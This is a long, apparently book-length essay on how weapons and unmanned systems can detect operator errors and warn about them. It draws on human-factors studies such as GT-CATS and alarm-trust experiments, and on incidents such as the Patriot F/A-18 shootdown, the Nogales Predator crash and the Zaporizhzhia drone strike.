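Once the weapon is on its way, the operator can correct an error only by aborting. Depending on the weapon, an abort command can make it turn back, disarm itself or crash somewhere empty. According to *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023), a US Defense Department plan to reduce civilian harm included "pre-planned post-launch abort" among the features that safety reviews of future weapons should consider. The department amended MIL-STD-882E in September 2023 to carry out this part of the plan. The amendments that Hales lists define civilian harm and direct programmes to identify requirements for reducing it, but none makes an abort function compulsory.

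An abort helps only if someone realises in time that something is wrong. Scharre notes that a supervisor may need time to understand that the system is misbehaving and work out what to do, on top of any delay in communications. The Patriot crew that shot down the F/A-18 had the means to abort but didn't recognise the error.

Some weapons don't offer even that chance. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia with about five others. According to the Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, which draws on a New York Times investigation, operators had launched them towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line. The drones had no radio link to an operator, and investigators found cameras but no antennas in the wreckage. The drone's software chose what to attack, most likely propane tanks of a kind it had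 been trained to recognise. It missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there, killing three.

Nothing in this account suggests that the operators entered anything wrongly. The miss looks like a fault of the machine, and sending such a drone into a city may have been a deliberate risk rather than an error. But without a link, the operators could not have corrected an error of their own either. If they had realised a minute after launch that they had chosen the wrong petrol station, or that people were sheltering nearby, they could not have called the drone back.

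A link might not have saved these three people, because the drone went wrong at the end of its flight and an operator watching the video would probably have had only seconds to react. The lack of a link matters more earlier in the flight, when an operator could have looked at the target area and called off the attack. More commonly on both sides of that war, an operator picks the target on video and software takes over for the last few seconds, even if jamming cuts the link. Nobody can abort at the very end in that case either, but a person has just looked at the target.

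Armies have good reasons to leave out the radio. Both sides jam signals so heavily that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach a target, and a transmission can reveal where the operator is. A fibre-optic cable avoids jamming and could carry an abort command, though the drone can't fly further than its cable.

If a weapon has a radio link, the designer has to decide what it should do when the link fails. Breaking off the attack is safer for bystanders, because the operator can no longer call the weapon back, but it lets an enemy defeat the weapon with a jammer. A compromise is to let the weapon continue only against a target that an operator has already approved, and only for a short time.

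Self-deactivation needs no communications link, because the weapon makes itself harmless after a set time or event. International rules from 1996 require two such mechanisms in anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. At least 90% of the mines must destroy themselves within 30 days, and a backup, such as a battery that runs flat, must ensure that no more than 1 in 1,000 of all the mines laid still works after 120 days. If one mine in ten fails to destroy itself, the backup may fail in only one of every hundred that remain. This is achievable because a battery runs flat whatever went wrong with the first mechanism.

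A timer can't prevent an attack in the first few minutes, so an autonomous weapon may need to deactivate after an event instead. A 1907 treaty prohibited torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing their target. A drone could similarly disarm its warhead whenever its camera loses the target. In Zaporizhzhia, the drone might then have damaged a wall without exploding, if its software had recognised that it was missing its target. But the same rule would disarm a drone that lost sight of a real target behind smoke for half a second.

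### The cost in time and missed engagements

Crews notice every valid attack that a barrier stops, but they usually can't see the harm that barriers prevent. Suppose, as an invented example, that a weapon has six barriers and each wrongly blocks 2% of valid attacks. If these failures are independent, about 89% of valid attacks go ahead (0.98^6). Suppose also that 50 out of 10,000 attempted attacks are errors, and the barriers stop 45 of them. The barriers also stop about 1,140 valid attacks, or roughly 25 for every error they stop.

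Whether a barrier is worth having depends on what happens when it blocks an attack that should have gone ahead. If the operator can correct the problem and attack the same bridge ten minutes later, little is lost. If the weapon defends a ship, blocking one shot may lead to more deaths than the operator's error would have. Barriers are therefore most justified when a weapon attacks fixed targets and nobody on its own side is in immediate danger. For last-second defence, measures that the crew completes beforehand make more sense, such as excluding airliner corridors.

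Barriers can also make a weapon more useful by giving troops reason to trust it. Hall (2017), an analyst on the US Joint Staff, argues in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* that troops won't use an autonomous weapon they don't trust to do what it should. A commander who has seen a drone attack his own side may stop using the rest, and the calculation should include those missed engagements too. Hall also warns that a cyber attack could disable an autonomous weapon or take control of it. An abort channel needs similar protection, because an enemy who can send the abort command can stop every attack.

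A barrier also gives no protection once a crew switches it off or stops paying attention to it. The captain of the McCain switched one off by ordering the backup steering mode. Operators of the Therac-25 had seen so many minor error messages that they routinely pressed a key to proceed. A designer can allow for this by making each bypass expire after a few minutes and recording its use. If crews bypass the same lock every day, the designer should find out why before blaming them.

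## How a system can detect that its operator has erred

Coordinates for the wrong house have the same format as coordinates for the right one, and both are on the map, so a system needs some standard other than the command itself to identify the error. *Critiquing systems for decision support* (Irandoust, 2006), a report for Canada's defence research agency, lists what software needs before it can criticise a person's decision: a model of expert performance, a model of the errors to look for, a way to detect them and a way to notify the user. Someone therefore has to specify in advance what makes a decision good and how it can go wrong.

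Detection is most useful for errors that operators won't notice by themselves. Pilots usually catch their own slips before anything worth reporting happens, but they have more trouble catching their lapses and mistakes. Unfortunately, software also needs much more information to detect that somebody has chosen the wrong target than to detect that a number has too many digits.

### Checks on the input

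The simplest detector compares an entry with a fact the system already stores and flags the entry if the difference exceeds a limit. It doesn't have to infer what the operator was trying to do.

Checking the distance between the target and the operator would have caught the error of the air controller in Afghanistan who gave a bomber his own position. The software should flag any target whose distance from the operator is within the weapon's blast radius plus the possible error in both positions. If the blast radius is 300 metres and each position may be off by 10 metres, the limit is 320 metres. The check would not detect danger to friendly soldiers whose positions the software doesn't have. It would also flag some correct commands, because troops in close combat sometimes ask for fire near themselves.

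A system can detect a badly aligned sensor by comparing two readings of the same quantity. A launcher's software could compare the heading its radar uses with the heading from the vehicle's navigation equipment. It could also compare the positions that airliners broadcast with the positions its radar shows. At a range of 20 kilometres, an alignment error of five degrees makes an aircraft appear about 1.7 kilometres from its true position. An error of 100 degrees, roughly what Iran reported for the unit that shot down Flight 752, makes it appear about 30 kilometres away from its true position. The check fails if both readings come from the same faulty instrument, because they will agree.

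Software can also check for values that are missing or impossible. In March 2002, artillery shells killed two American soldiers during training at Fort Drum, New York. According to press accounts, the crew had not entered the target's altitude, and the fire-control software had defaulted to zero. The software could have detected the error by comparing that value with a terrain map, since the ground there is well above sea level.

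The software calculates the age of target data by subtracting the date of the last check from today's date. The maximum allowed age should depend on the target, because a missile launcher can move within an hour while a bridge stays in place for decades. The calculation is wrong if the recorded date is instead when somebody last saved the file, because correcting the spelling of a village name would then make ten-year-old target data look new.

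A check for protected sites measures the distance from the target to every hospital, school and other protected site on a list. It flags any site closer than the blast radius plus the distance by which the weapon is likely to miss. It can name the site, so the operator knows what to look at. But it misses any site that isn't on the list. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that analysts in the Minab case either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the targeting database, so a check against that database would not have flagged the school. A check against a second list from another source might have, since Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

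These checks run quickly and need little computing power, and an engineer can test them thoroughly, but each finds only the kind of error its designer anticipated.

### Comparing actions with a model of the task

None of these checks can determine whether this is the right moment to release a lock. For that, the software needs a description of the operator's job. *Pilot interaction with automated airborne decision making systems* describes an early program of this kind, which compared pilots' actions with a script and dealt mainly with slips during checklists. A script suits a checklist because the steps come in a fixed order, but most of a pilot's work has no fixed order.

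In the early 1980s, researchers at Georgia Tech developed a more flexible approach, the operator function model, which breaks a job down into smaller and smaller activities and describes when each one starts and stops. *GT-CATS* (Callantine, Mitchell and Palmer, 1999) reports that software based on this model explained the actions of satellite controllers well. The software did poorly with the crew of an older airliner, the Boeing 727, whose navigation consisted mostly of continuous adjustments. The GT-CATS system was a version for the more automated Boeing 757 and 767, where pilots do much of their work by pressing buttons and setting numbers.

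*Activity Tracking for Pilot Error Detection from Flight Data* (Callantine, 2002) explains how a later version works. The program takes in the state of the aircraft, the pilots' actions and the instructions from air traffic control. It summarizes the state and the instructions, noting for instance that the altitude on the autopilot panel doesn't match the one the controller gave. It predicts an activity in the model when the conditions for that activity, and for the larger tasks it belongs to, are met. When a pilot does something, the program looks for a matching prediction. If there is none, it waits for more data to see whether the action produced an acceptable result in some other way. It then marks the action as correct, wrong, or right but with the wrong value. It can also report that a pilot didn't take a predicted action.

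Callantine ran the program on data from a NASA Boeing 757. A controller had just cleared the crew to climb from 12,000 to 16,000 feet, so the program predicted that a pilot would dial in the new altitude. Instead, a pilot pressed the button for an automatic climb mode that can't engage until the new altitude is dialed in. The data still showed the aircraft holding 12,000 feet, and the program marked the press as an error. Later a pilot pressed the button for a different climb mode. The program hadn't predicted that either, but the mode engaged, so it counted the press as an acceptable alternative. The errors were harmless, and they were errors only by the model's standard, because this was a test flight, where Callantine concedes that strict procedures make little sense.

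In the 1999 evaluation of GT-CATS, ten airline pilots each flew five scenarios in a simulator and took 2,089 actions between them. The program predicted and correctly explained 51% of these actions, and it explained another 28% after the fact. Only about two percentage points of the remaining 21% were pilot errors, so if the program had raised an alarm at every action it couldn't explain, roughly one alarm in ten would have been real. Callantine and colleagues thought that minor changes to the model would account for another 13% of the actions, which would raise the share of real alarms to about one in four, but they had not tested the changes.

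Many of the unexplained actions were sensible habits that the model left out. About 36% were heading adjustments, which pilots made to keep a line on their display aligned with the route so they could monitor the autopilot more easily. The most common real error was pressing the button for a climb mode after the aircraft had already begun to level off by itself. Some of the pilots hadn't noticed the change, and hidden mode changes like this lead to automation surprise.

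Omissions were harder to identify. The program predicted 317 actions that the pilots did not take, but the researchers recorded only one of these as an error of omission. In the other 316 cases, the situation had changed or the pilot had chosen a different method, so an alarm for every missing action would almost always have been false.

The 2% also does not include errors in the numbers pilots entered. If a pilot set the altitude when GT-CATS predicted it but dialled the wrong figure, the program counted the action as explained. The later version can catch this error because it compares the figure with the controller's instruction. A weapon's software could likewise compare a typed coordinate with the original target request, if the request arrives as data rather than by voice radio.

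A task model might have prevented the accident in Channel Islands Harbor by blocking release of the lock until the boat was at sea and free of its towboat. The Patriot battery that shot down the F/A-18 is a harder case. A model could flag a launcher that goes to ready in automatic mode, but going to ready would have been correct against a real missile, and the radar data appeared to show one. Callantine says his method relies on good data and a correctly working system. Writing the model would also be difficult, because Hawley and colleagues found that the air-defence supervisor's job was poorly understood, and an engineer can't write good rules for such a job.

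The alternative to writing rules is to train a model on recordings of past operators, so that it learns to infer an operator's intention from the first few actions. It could pick up useful habits that no manual mentions, like the heading adjustments. But it learns what operators usually do, which may not be what they should do. If most crews leave a sentry gun in automatic mode overnight, against orders, the model will treat a crew that switches to manual as unusual. Recordings also contain few serious errors and probably little combat, where the model would matter most. Trainers can stage errors in a simulator to provide more examples, though operators may behave differently when they err on purpose.

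### Objecting after the operator has decided

A critiquing system, or critic, waits for the person to reach a decision and then comments on it. A spelling checker is an example. Unlike an ordinary advisory program, which takes in a problem and produces an answer, a critic also takes in the person's answer. Having the operator decide first matters because an operator who sees the machine's answer first may never form his own opinion.

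Irandoust distinguishes comparative critics, which work out their own solution and report how the user's differs, from analytical critics, which check the user's solution against rules and known kinds of error. A comparative critic causes problems where several very different plans are acceptable. If a commander sends a drone along the river and the software would have sent it along the road, the difference doesn't show that the commander has erred. Irandoust notes that in military applications many of the alternatives cannot be judged right or wrong. When the two plans differ completely, the critic may also be unable to identify what is wrong with the commander's.

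An analytical critic avoids this because it doesn't need a solution of its own. It can flag a route that crosses an airliner corridor without knowing the best route. But it will pass a bad plan that breaks none of its rules. For a strike plan, an analytical critic would mostly consist of the input checks described above, each with an explanation.

Experiments in blood banks suggest that critiquing programs can work. Medical technologists there identify the antibodies in a patient's blood to help determine which blood the patient can safely receive. *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1995) compared technologists who had a critiquing program with others who had no decision support. Over four cases, those with the program misdiagnosed less often. If the program had no effect, a difference that large would occur by chance fewer than five times in a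 million. On a case beyond the program's competence, technologists who had it still did better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

*Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 2020) compared two ways a computer could help technologists with an analysis. In the first, the computer completed parts of the analysis whenever the technologist asked. In the second, the technologists did the analysis themselves while the computer criticised it. Technologists made 29% more errors with the first version than with the second. This was a pilot study with 32 participants, and it doesn't show how either group would have done without a computer.

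The result fits what is known about over-trust, since people who do the work themselves look at the evidence before the machine comments. But a laboratory can confirm the correct answer for a blood sample, and technologists don't have to decide in seconds whether a radar track is a missile. Deciding first also offers little protection against a bad objection, as Holbrook's randomly disagreeing robot showed. A critic should therefore object only when it can show evidence.

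### Watching the operator instead of the command

Some systems monitor the operator's eyes, heart or brain activity with a camera or electrodes, and software estimates whether the operator is drowsy, overloaded or looking in the wrong place. These systems don't need a model of the target or the mission.

Drowsiness is probably the easiest of these to measure, commonly by the share of time the eyes are at least 80% closed. In a 1998 study for the US Federal Highway Administration, David Dinges and colleagues found that this measure tracked lapses of attention in sleep-deprived people better than the other drowsiness measures they tested.

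In a 2003 study of workload, Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell recorded the brain activity, eyes, heart and breathing of seven people doing simulated flight tasks. A neural network classified each person's state in real time, correctly identifying a baseline condition 85% of the time, an easy task 82% and a hard task 86%. These are good results, but the study used three distinct conditions, and an operator's real workload varies continuously.

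Eye tracking can show that an operator skipped a check. If an operator approves a target but has not looked at the video in the previous ten seconds, the software can flag the approval. Eye tracking can't show whether an operator who did look understood the picture. In 2007, Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tracked the eyes of 20 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots often failed to check which mode the automation was in, and sometimes they looked at the mode display without working out what it meant for the aircraft.

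All of these measure conditions that make errors more likely, rather than the errors themselves. A tired operator usually still types the right coordinate. Suppose a rested operator gets one command in 1,000 wrong. Even if overload multiplied that rate by 11, HEART's maximum factor for time pressure, about 99% of the operator's commands would still be correct. A warning from a state monitor is therefore a good reason to relieve the operator or ask for a second check, but it is weak evidence that a particular command is wrong.

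Brain signals can indicate an error more directly. In 2003, Lucas Parra and colleagues detected a brain signal that appears just after a person makes an error and realises it. They used it to correct people's answers automatically in a simple visual task, which improved performance by 21% on average. This method could only help with slips, since a soldier who believes that the farmer is an infiltrator is not aware of any error. It also requires the soldier to wear electrodes.

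### Why most flags can be false

When operator errors are rare, a detector that is right 95% of the time can still be wrong nearly every time it raises a flag. Suppose operators enter 100,000 commands and one in 1,000 is wrong. A detector that catches 95% of errors will flag 95 of the 100 wrong commands. If it also wrongly flags 5% of correct commands, it will flag 4,995 of the other 99,900. Only 95 of its 5,090 flags, fewer than 2 in 100, will mark real errors.

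If a share *e* of commands is wrong, and the detector flags a share *s* of the wrong commands and a share *f* of the correct ones, the proportion of flags that are real is *es* / [*es* + (1 − *e*)*f*]. When errors are rare, *f* affects this proportion far more than *s* does. For example, if one command in 1,000 is wrong and *f* is 5%, raising *s* from 95% to 100% would catch five more of every 100 errors, but fewer than 2 flags in 100 would be real. Cutting *f* to 0.1% would make nearly half of them real.

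A designer can cut *f* by narrowing the check or by raising a flag only when two detectors agree. For example, a check for targets at the operator's own position will rarely flag a correct command, because such a target is almost always an error, but it will miss every other kind of error. The table shows the effect of each method, using invented rates for the narrow checks.

| Detector | Wrong commands caught, out of 100 | Correct commands flagged, out of 99,900 | Flags that are real |
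|---|---|---|---|
| One broad detector | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| Two independent broad detectors that must agree | 90 | 250 | 27% |
| Two that must agree but share half their false flags | 90 | 2,498 | 3.5% |
| One narrow check | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Five narrow checks for different errors | 50 | 50 | 50% |

Two detectors help a great deal if their false flags are independent, but very little otherwise. Independence is hard to achieve because detectors, like human checkers, often rely on the same information. If both detectors use the same outdated map, both will flag a correct attack on a building the map doesn't show. A second camera or a separate database therefore helps more than a second program that analyses the same data.

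Five narrow checks catch fewer errors than the broad detector, but they produce about one false flag for every real one, while the broad detector produces 53. A crew that sees so many false flags will probably stop reading them. The broad detector can still be useful if its flags go to other software first. A flag could trigger a search for a newer image, for instance, and reach the operator only if the image shows a change.

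Another approach is to use the detector when errors are common. If operators got one in 20 commands wrong just after a restart, half of the broad detector's flags at those moments would identify real errors. A fatigue or workload monitor could also signal when the software should apply a stricter check.

The GT-CATS results show how much the reliability of a detector's flags depends on how often operators err. About one in 50 of the pilots' actions was an error of the kind the researchers counted, and roughly one in ten of the actions the program could not explain was such an error. If only one action in 1,000 had been an error and the program had failed to explain the same share of correct actions, the figure would have been about one in 200. A developer who tests a detector on scenarios full of staged errors will therefore overestimate what share of its flags will be real errors in ordinary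 use. The test should also include a long run of ordinary commands, because false flags come from those.

### Errors that match all the data

A system can't detect an operator's error if its inputs are the same as they would be if the operator were right. Suppose the target file describes a military compound, the last image is several years old, and part of the compound has since become a school. The software receives the same coordinate, image and approval whether that part is now a school or still military. It therefore can't distinguish the two cases, and must flag either every target of this kind or none.

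The reviewers in the Minab case may have been in this position. Albergotti, citing former officials and people familiar with the campaign, writes that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared current satellite images with older ones. The newer images showed added walls and a separate entrance. A more capable program given the same outdated file would have had no more evidence of the error than they did. For this kind of error, it is better to spend money on current data than on better analysis.

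Fresh data won't settle every case either. Two officers may look at the same accurate picture of a bridge, with a column of refugees an hour away, and disagree about whether to attack now or wait until the refugees have crossed. The rules may permit both choices. If the officer who attacks is wrong, he gave too little weight to the people who needed the bridge, and a system can't look up the correct weight in a database.

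## How a system should tell the operator about an error

When a system detects a likely operator error, a person usually still has to correct it. They must notice the warning, work out what is wrong and find the right control, often while doing another task.

In April 2006 the US border agency was flying an unarmed Predator B drone near Nogales, Arizona, when the pilot's console froze and he moved to the one beside it. One lever on the second console adjusted the camera when a colleague sat there, but controlled the engine's fuel once the pilot flew from it. He hadn't matched its position to the lever on the first console, so the engine stopped. According to the NTSB, he saw that the drone was losing height but did not work out the cause in time. He deliberately cut the radio link so that the drone would follow its lost-link programme, which began with a climb. With its engine stopped, the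 drone could not climb, and it crashed. The board recommended clearer visual and audible warnings for critical faults, ranked by urgency.

### What the message should contain

A useful message covers six points: what somebody commanded, how the system interpreted the command, why there is a conflict, what will happen if nobody acts, how to correct the error, and how much time is left.

Suppose that somebody on a dock accidentally releases the autonomy lock of a drone boat under tow, as in Channel Islands Harbor. A poor message, invented here, might read:

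> WARNING 217: AUTONOMY STATE CHANGE. ACKNOWLEDGE? Y/N

This is accurate, but the operator has to remember what 217 means and guess which boat it refers to. Pressing Y clears the screen and leaves the lock off. A better message might read:

> BOAT 7 UNLOCKED UNDER TOW. PRESS LOCK.
>
> Dock console 2 sent "release lock" at 15:28:04. The boat accepted it and can now start in autonomous mode. The lock should be on because the tow line is attached and the boat is inside the harbour. The engine is in neutral. If autonomy starts, the boat will drive off and may capsize the towboat, and you will have about three seconds to press STOP.

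The whole text takes about 18 seconds to read at an ordinary 240 words a minute, but the top line takes less than two. An operator who knows at once that the release was a slip can press the button without reading further. One who meant to release the lock, perhaps because he thinks the boat is already at sea, needs the details. Telling him that the tow line is still attached might help, whereas asking "Are you sure?" would not.

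Showing how the system interpreted a command matters most when the same entry can have two meanings. An operator who types a latitude of 34.15 may mean decimal degrees, while the software reads it as 34 degrees and 15 minutes. The two points are about 11 kilometres apart. Repeating "34.15" to the operator would hide the error, but a marker on a map with the name of the nearest village would probably reveal it.

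The message also depends on what the system can sense. If the boat has no sensor on its tow line, someone has to enter that it is under tow, and forgetting to do so would be another error.

### Who should receive it

The dock operator may not know that he has sent anything, so the system should send the error message to him and to whoever is supervising the boat, if that is someone else. But if both receive the same text, each may leave the problem to the other. The message should therefore name who should act and show everyone else whether that person has done so.

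In Channel Islands Harbor, the person in most danger was the towboat's captain, who could not control the drone. A message on the dock operator's screen would have reached him only if the operator had then radioed him. A horn and a flashing light on the drone would have warned him directly, and sooner if they started when the lock came off rather than when the engine engaged. He would also have needed to know beforehand what the signal meant and whether to cast off the line or steer clear.

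People with no connection to the mission may need a warning too. In August 2024 a 45-foot pleasure boat on Lake Erie ran over a surfboard-shaped research drone at about 20 knots. The drone's remote pilot, working from home, had left it in a "hold mode" that kept it in position, with its navigation cameras off. The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety* reports that the drone rose only about a foot above the water, in three-foot waves, and would probably have shown up poorly on radar. The NTSB concluded that the boater could not easily have perceived the drone and that the drone's operators had not monitored it adequately. Even a perfect alarm on the pilot's screen would have done little for the boater unless the drone could also be seen or heard.

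### How much time is left

A time budget shows whether a message can help. For example, an unmanned vehicle moving at 20 metres a second is 400 metres from a limit it must not cross. It will reach the limit in 20 seconds, but the operator has much less time. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Step | Time used | Time remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle is 400 metres from the limit | – | 20 seconds |
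| Allowance for braking | 2.5 seconds | 17.5 seconds |
| The report travels to the console | 1 second | 16.5 seconds |
| The operator notices it | 4 seconds | 12.5 seconds |
| The operator understands it | 6 seconds | 6.5 seconds |
| The operator finds and presses the control | 3 seconds | 3.5 seconds |
| The command travels back | 1 second | 2.5 seconds |

The braking allowance assumes that the vehicle slows by 4 metres per second every second. At speed *v* and deceleration *a*, it needs *v*²/2*a*, or 50 metres, to stop, so it must start braking 350 metres from its present position.

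The wording of the message matters because the margin is only 2.5 seconds. If a confusing message takes ten seconds to understand instead of six, the vehicle starts braking 1.5 seconds late and stops 30 metres past the limit. A countdown on the screen should start at 15.5 seconds rather than 20, because that is how long the operator has after the message arrives to send a command that would still work.

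Doubling the vehicle's speed more than doubles how far before the limit it has to send its warning. At 20 metres a second, the vehicle travels 300 metres during the 15 seconds of delays in the table and needs another 50 metres to brake, so it has to send the warning at least 350 metres before the limit. At 40 metres a second, it travels 600 metres during the delays and needs 200 metres to brake, so it has to send the warning at least 800 metres before the limit.

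A designer should base the time budget on slow responses rather than average ones. If the median time to notice the message is four seconds, half of operators will take longer. Warning earlier gives them more time, but more of the warnings will be false, because many vehicles heading for a limit will turn before they reach it. If even a quick operator would not have enough time to respond, better wording can't help, and the designer needs a barrier that works without the operator.

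### What false alarms and misses do to an operator

An operator complies with an alarm system by acting when it sounds, and relies on it by attending to other work when it is silent. The human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer separated compliance from reliance because compliance should depend on how often an alarm is real, while reliance should depend on how often silence means that nothing is wrong.

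Fewer than 2 in 100 flags from the broad detector described earlier marked a real error. But of the 94,910 commands it did not flag, only five were wrong, or about one in 19,000. By Meyer's reasoning, its operator should check a flag before acting on it but can safely relax when there is none. In 2002 Meyer and Yuval Bitan pointed out that better operators receive worse warnings, because they make fewer errors for the system to catch and so a larger share of their alarms is false.

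Experiments suggest that people don't keep the two responses as separate as they should. In *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, Dixon and Wickens had people fly a simulated drone and search for targets while an imperfect aid monitored the drone's gauges for failures. As expected, people relied less on the aid when it missed more failures. More false alarms seemed to reduce both compliance and reliance, though the statistical evidence was weak. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked participants' eyes during a similar task. People looked more at the gauges and less at their other tasks when false alarms were frequent.

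*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) reports a stronger test. In it, 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that was hard to read. A failure occurred in half of the 80 trials. Some students had no aid, some had a perfect one, and the rest had an aid that was wrong in 40% of trials. The imperfect aid's errors were all false alarms for one group and all misses for another. The students knew which kind of error their aid tended to make.

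Students whose aid gave false alarms obeyed 93% of its true alarms and 35% of its false ones. Students whose aid missed failures caught about 95% of the failures it missed, but also reported a failure in 18% of the trials in which the aid was correctly silent. These rates work out to about 15 wrong answers in 80 trials with the aid that gave false alarms and 9 with the aid that missed failures. The students who received false alarms were also worse at telling failures from normal readings than students who had no aid.

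The joystick results are more surprising. Students in the false-alarm group steered significantly worse than those with a perfect aid while the aid was silent, although its silence always meant that nothing was wrong. Presumably the false alarms had damaged their trust in silence as well as in alarms, so they kept checking the gauge.

Each group had only about eight students, and real failures are much rarer than one trial in two. The finding also isn't universal. In 2007 Christopher Wickens and Angela Colcombe gave student pilots an alert for aircraft on a collision course. As the alert became more prone to false alarms, the pilots complied less but flew better, and the researchers concluded that misses were the more harmful error. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) note in *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* that it is unclear whether false alarms and misses have different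 effects because people notice one more easily or because they lose trust in the system.

The cause of false alarms may matter as much as their number. In a driving simulator, Monica Lees and John Lee (2007) compared alarms that seemed random with alarms that were unnecessary but had a visible cause, such as a car that turned out not to be a danger. The random alarms reduced trust and compliance, while the understandable ones could increase them. An operator who reads only "target error" cannot tell a reasonable warning from a fault, but one who reads "target is within 300 metres of a listed school" may forgive the alarm after finding that the school has moved.

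### Warnings that state how likely an error is

A system can also grade its warnings by likelihood, for instance by marking a likely error in red and a possible one in amber. In 1988 Robert Sorkin, Barry Kantowitz and Susan Kantowitz tested such warnings, given by colour or synthetic voice, on people who were steering a target and judging a set of numbers at the same time. The warnings helped people divide their attention between the two tasks without necessarily adding to their workload. Rebecca Wiczorek and Dietrich Manzey (2014) found that people with graded alarms trusted the system more, complied more and did better at both tasks than people with an on-off alarm. When participants could also check the raw data, only those with the on-off alarm did worse at their other task.

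Wickens and Colcombe, however, found no benefit from three levels over two. One reason to expect mixed results is that grading helps only as far as the detector can separate real errors from false alarms. Suppose that the broad detector can sort its 5,090 flags into 100 red ones, of which 50 are real errors, and 4,990 amber ones, of which 45 are. A red flag deserves immediate attention. An amber flag is right less than 1% of the time, so a busy operator will ignore it, but nearly half of the errors that the detector catches are among the amber flags. The system should send the amber flags to a planner who has time to check them, rather than to the crew.

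### What the screen should show all the time

An alarm signals a change, but an operator who has just sat down or looked back at the screen needs to know the system's current state. The most important items are its mode, any failed sensor and what the system will do next.

A mode label should describe what the system will do. On the Patriot batteries of 2003, the label "automatic" was correct but easy to forget. "Launcher 3 will fire as soon as it is ready" would have shown the tactical director that the mode conflicted with an order meant only to prepare the launcher, provided the label was visible at battalion headquarters. The label must be large enough to notice and must change when the launcher's status changes. If the mode changes without a command, the label should also move or flash for a few seconds, because operators often fail to check a mode display they have no reason to doubt.

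A display should distinguish a failed sensor from a working one that has found nothing. The crew of USS Gettysburg did not know that their IFF had failed, and "not asked: our equipment has failed" on a screen would have meant something quite different to them from "asked, no reply". The remote pilot on Lake Erie had switched his cameras off himself, but a permanent line such as "cameras off, no lookout" would at least have reminded him, or a colleague taking over, that nobody was watching the water.

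Making every console look the same may help operators who switch between vehicles. *Interfaces for Ground and Air Military Robots* (2005), a National Research Council workshop summary, warns that it can also cause errors, because the operator may not form a separate picture of how each vehicle behaves. If one drone returns home when it loses its link and another continues to its target, their consoles can share a layout but should display that difference prominently.

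An operator can take in only so much information at once. In the UNIDIR report *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Puscas (2022) describes the interface as an important means of control, since operators use it to monitor, deactivate or override a weapon. She expects interfaces to become more complex as weapons become more autonomous. A designer who adds a status line for every function may make the one that shows the mode harder to notice.

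### Whether explanations help operators catch errors

Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory sorted the information an operator might need into three levels. The first covers the system's goals and current actions, the second covers its reasons, and the third covers its predictions and their uncertainty. They call showing this information "transparency".

In 2016, Joseph Mercado, Chen and colleagues tested whether people make better decisions when a computer shows more of the basis for its recommendations. Participants directed several kinds of unmanned vehicle through a computer that recommended two plans for each mission and ranked them. In three of every eight missions the top plan was wrong because the computer lacked outside information such as the commander's intent. Participants completed one set of missions with only the basic plan on the screen, another with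 the computer's reasons added, and a third with its predictions and uncertainty as well. They chose the right plan more often as the display showed more, and they also trusted the computer more. They did not take longer to respond, and neither their own ratings nor objective measures showed a higher workload.

That is a good result, since one would expect extra information to take time to read. But participants had only two plans to compare, and they weren't under the time pressure of an approaching missile. In another of the laboratory's experiments, Julia Wright, Chen and colleagues had people supervise a simulated convoy while a program recommended changes of route. Giving the program's reasons made people less complacent when they had little other information. Adding details that made the situation more ambiguous made them more complacent, and they followed bad recommendations more often.

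Studies outside the military are less encouraging. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer, whether or not it was right, and did not make the person and AI together more accurate. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and that explanations made no significant difference.

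Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in 2023 that an explanation improves a decision only when it helps the person verify the answer. That may account for much of the disagreement. Mercado's participants could compare the computer's reasons with orders that it didn't have, but someone who sees only which words or pixels influenced an AI's answer often has nothing to compare them with. An operator can check "The launcher is missing from this morning's image", while "This is a missile launcher because of its shape" may reassure the operator without helping. Puscas also supports explanations but warns that explanatory displays add complexity and can compromise human control.

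### When the link fails

An operator can act only on the last report that arrived, so the screen should show how old that report is. If a drone flying at up to 20 metres a second has been silent for 40 seconds, it could be anywhere within 800 metres of its last reported position. A circle around that position whose radius grows by 20 metres every second is more accurate than a fixed symbol, which wrongly implies that the drone's current position is known. The circle also shows the operator which friendly units may need a warning by other means.

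The screen should also show what the drone is programmed to do if it loses its link, and when it will do it. The pilot at Nogales knew the lost-link programme but didn't know that the engine had stopped, so he was relying on a plan the drone could no longer carry out. Before an operator deliberately cuts the link, the console should check whether the drone's last reported condition allows it to carry out the plan.

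### Several vehicles and one operator

Even a clear error message may come too late when one person supervises several vehicles. In the workshop summary, Charles Shoemaker of the Army Research Laboratory reported that experimental ground robots had operated autonomously about 88% of the time, and that each human intervention lasted one to three minutes. At that rate, eight robots would keep an operator busy nearly all the time. If the robots needed help independently of one another, then when one called, there would be a 59% chance (1 − 0.88^7) that at least one of the other seven also needed help. With four robots, the chance would be 32%.

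Those robots were driving cross-country in the early 2000s, and newer ones may need less help. But even a one-minute wait is three times the whole 20-second budget worked out above. Wohleber et al. (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, note that operating several drones, unlike ordinary watchkeeping, requires the operator to switch attention between tasks. Each switch adds to the time needed to understand a message.

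The console should sort messages by how soon the operator must act, not by when they arrived. One operator error can affect every vehicle at once, so the console should not assume that faults in different vehicles are independent. It should combine messages that have the same cause. If an operator draws one area wrongly for 12 drones, one message about the area is more useful than 12 about the drones.

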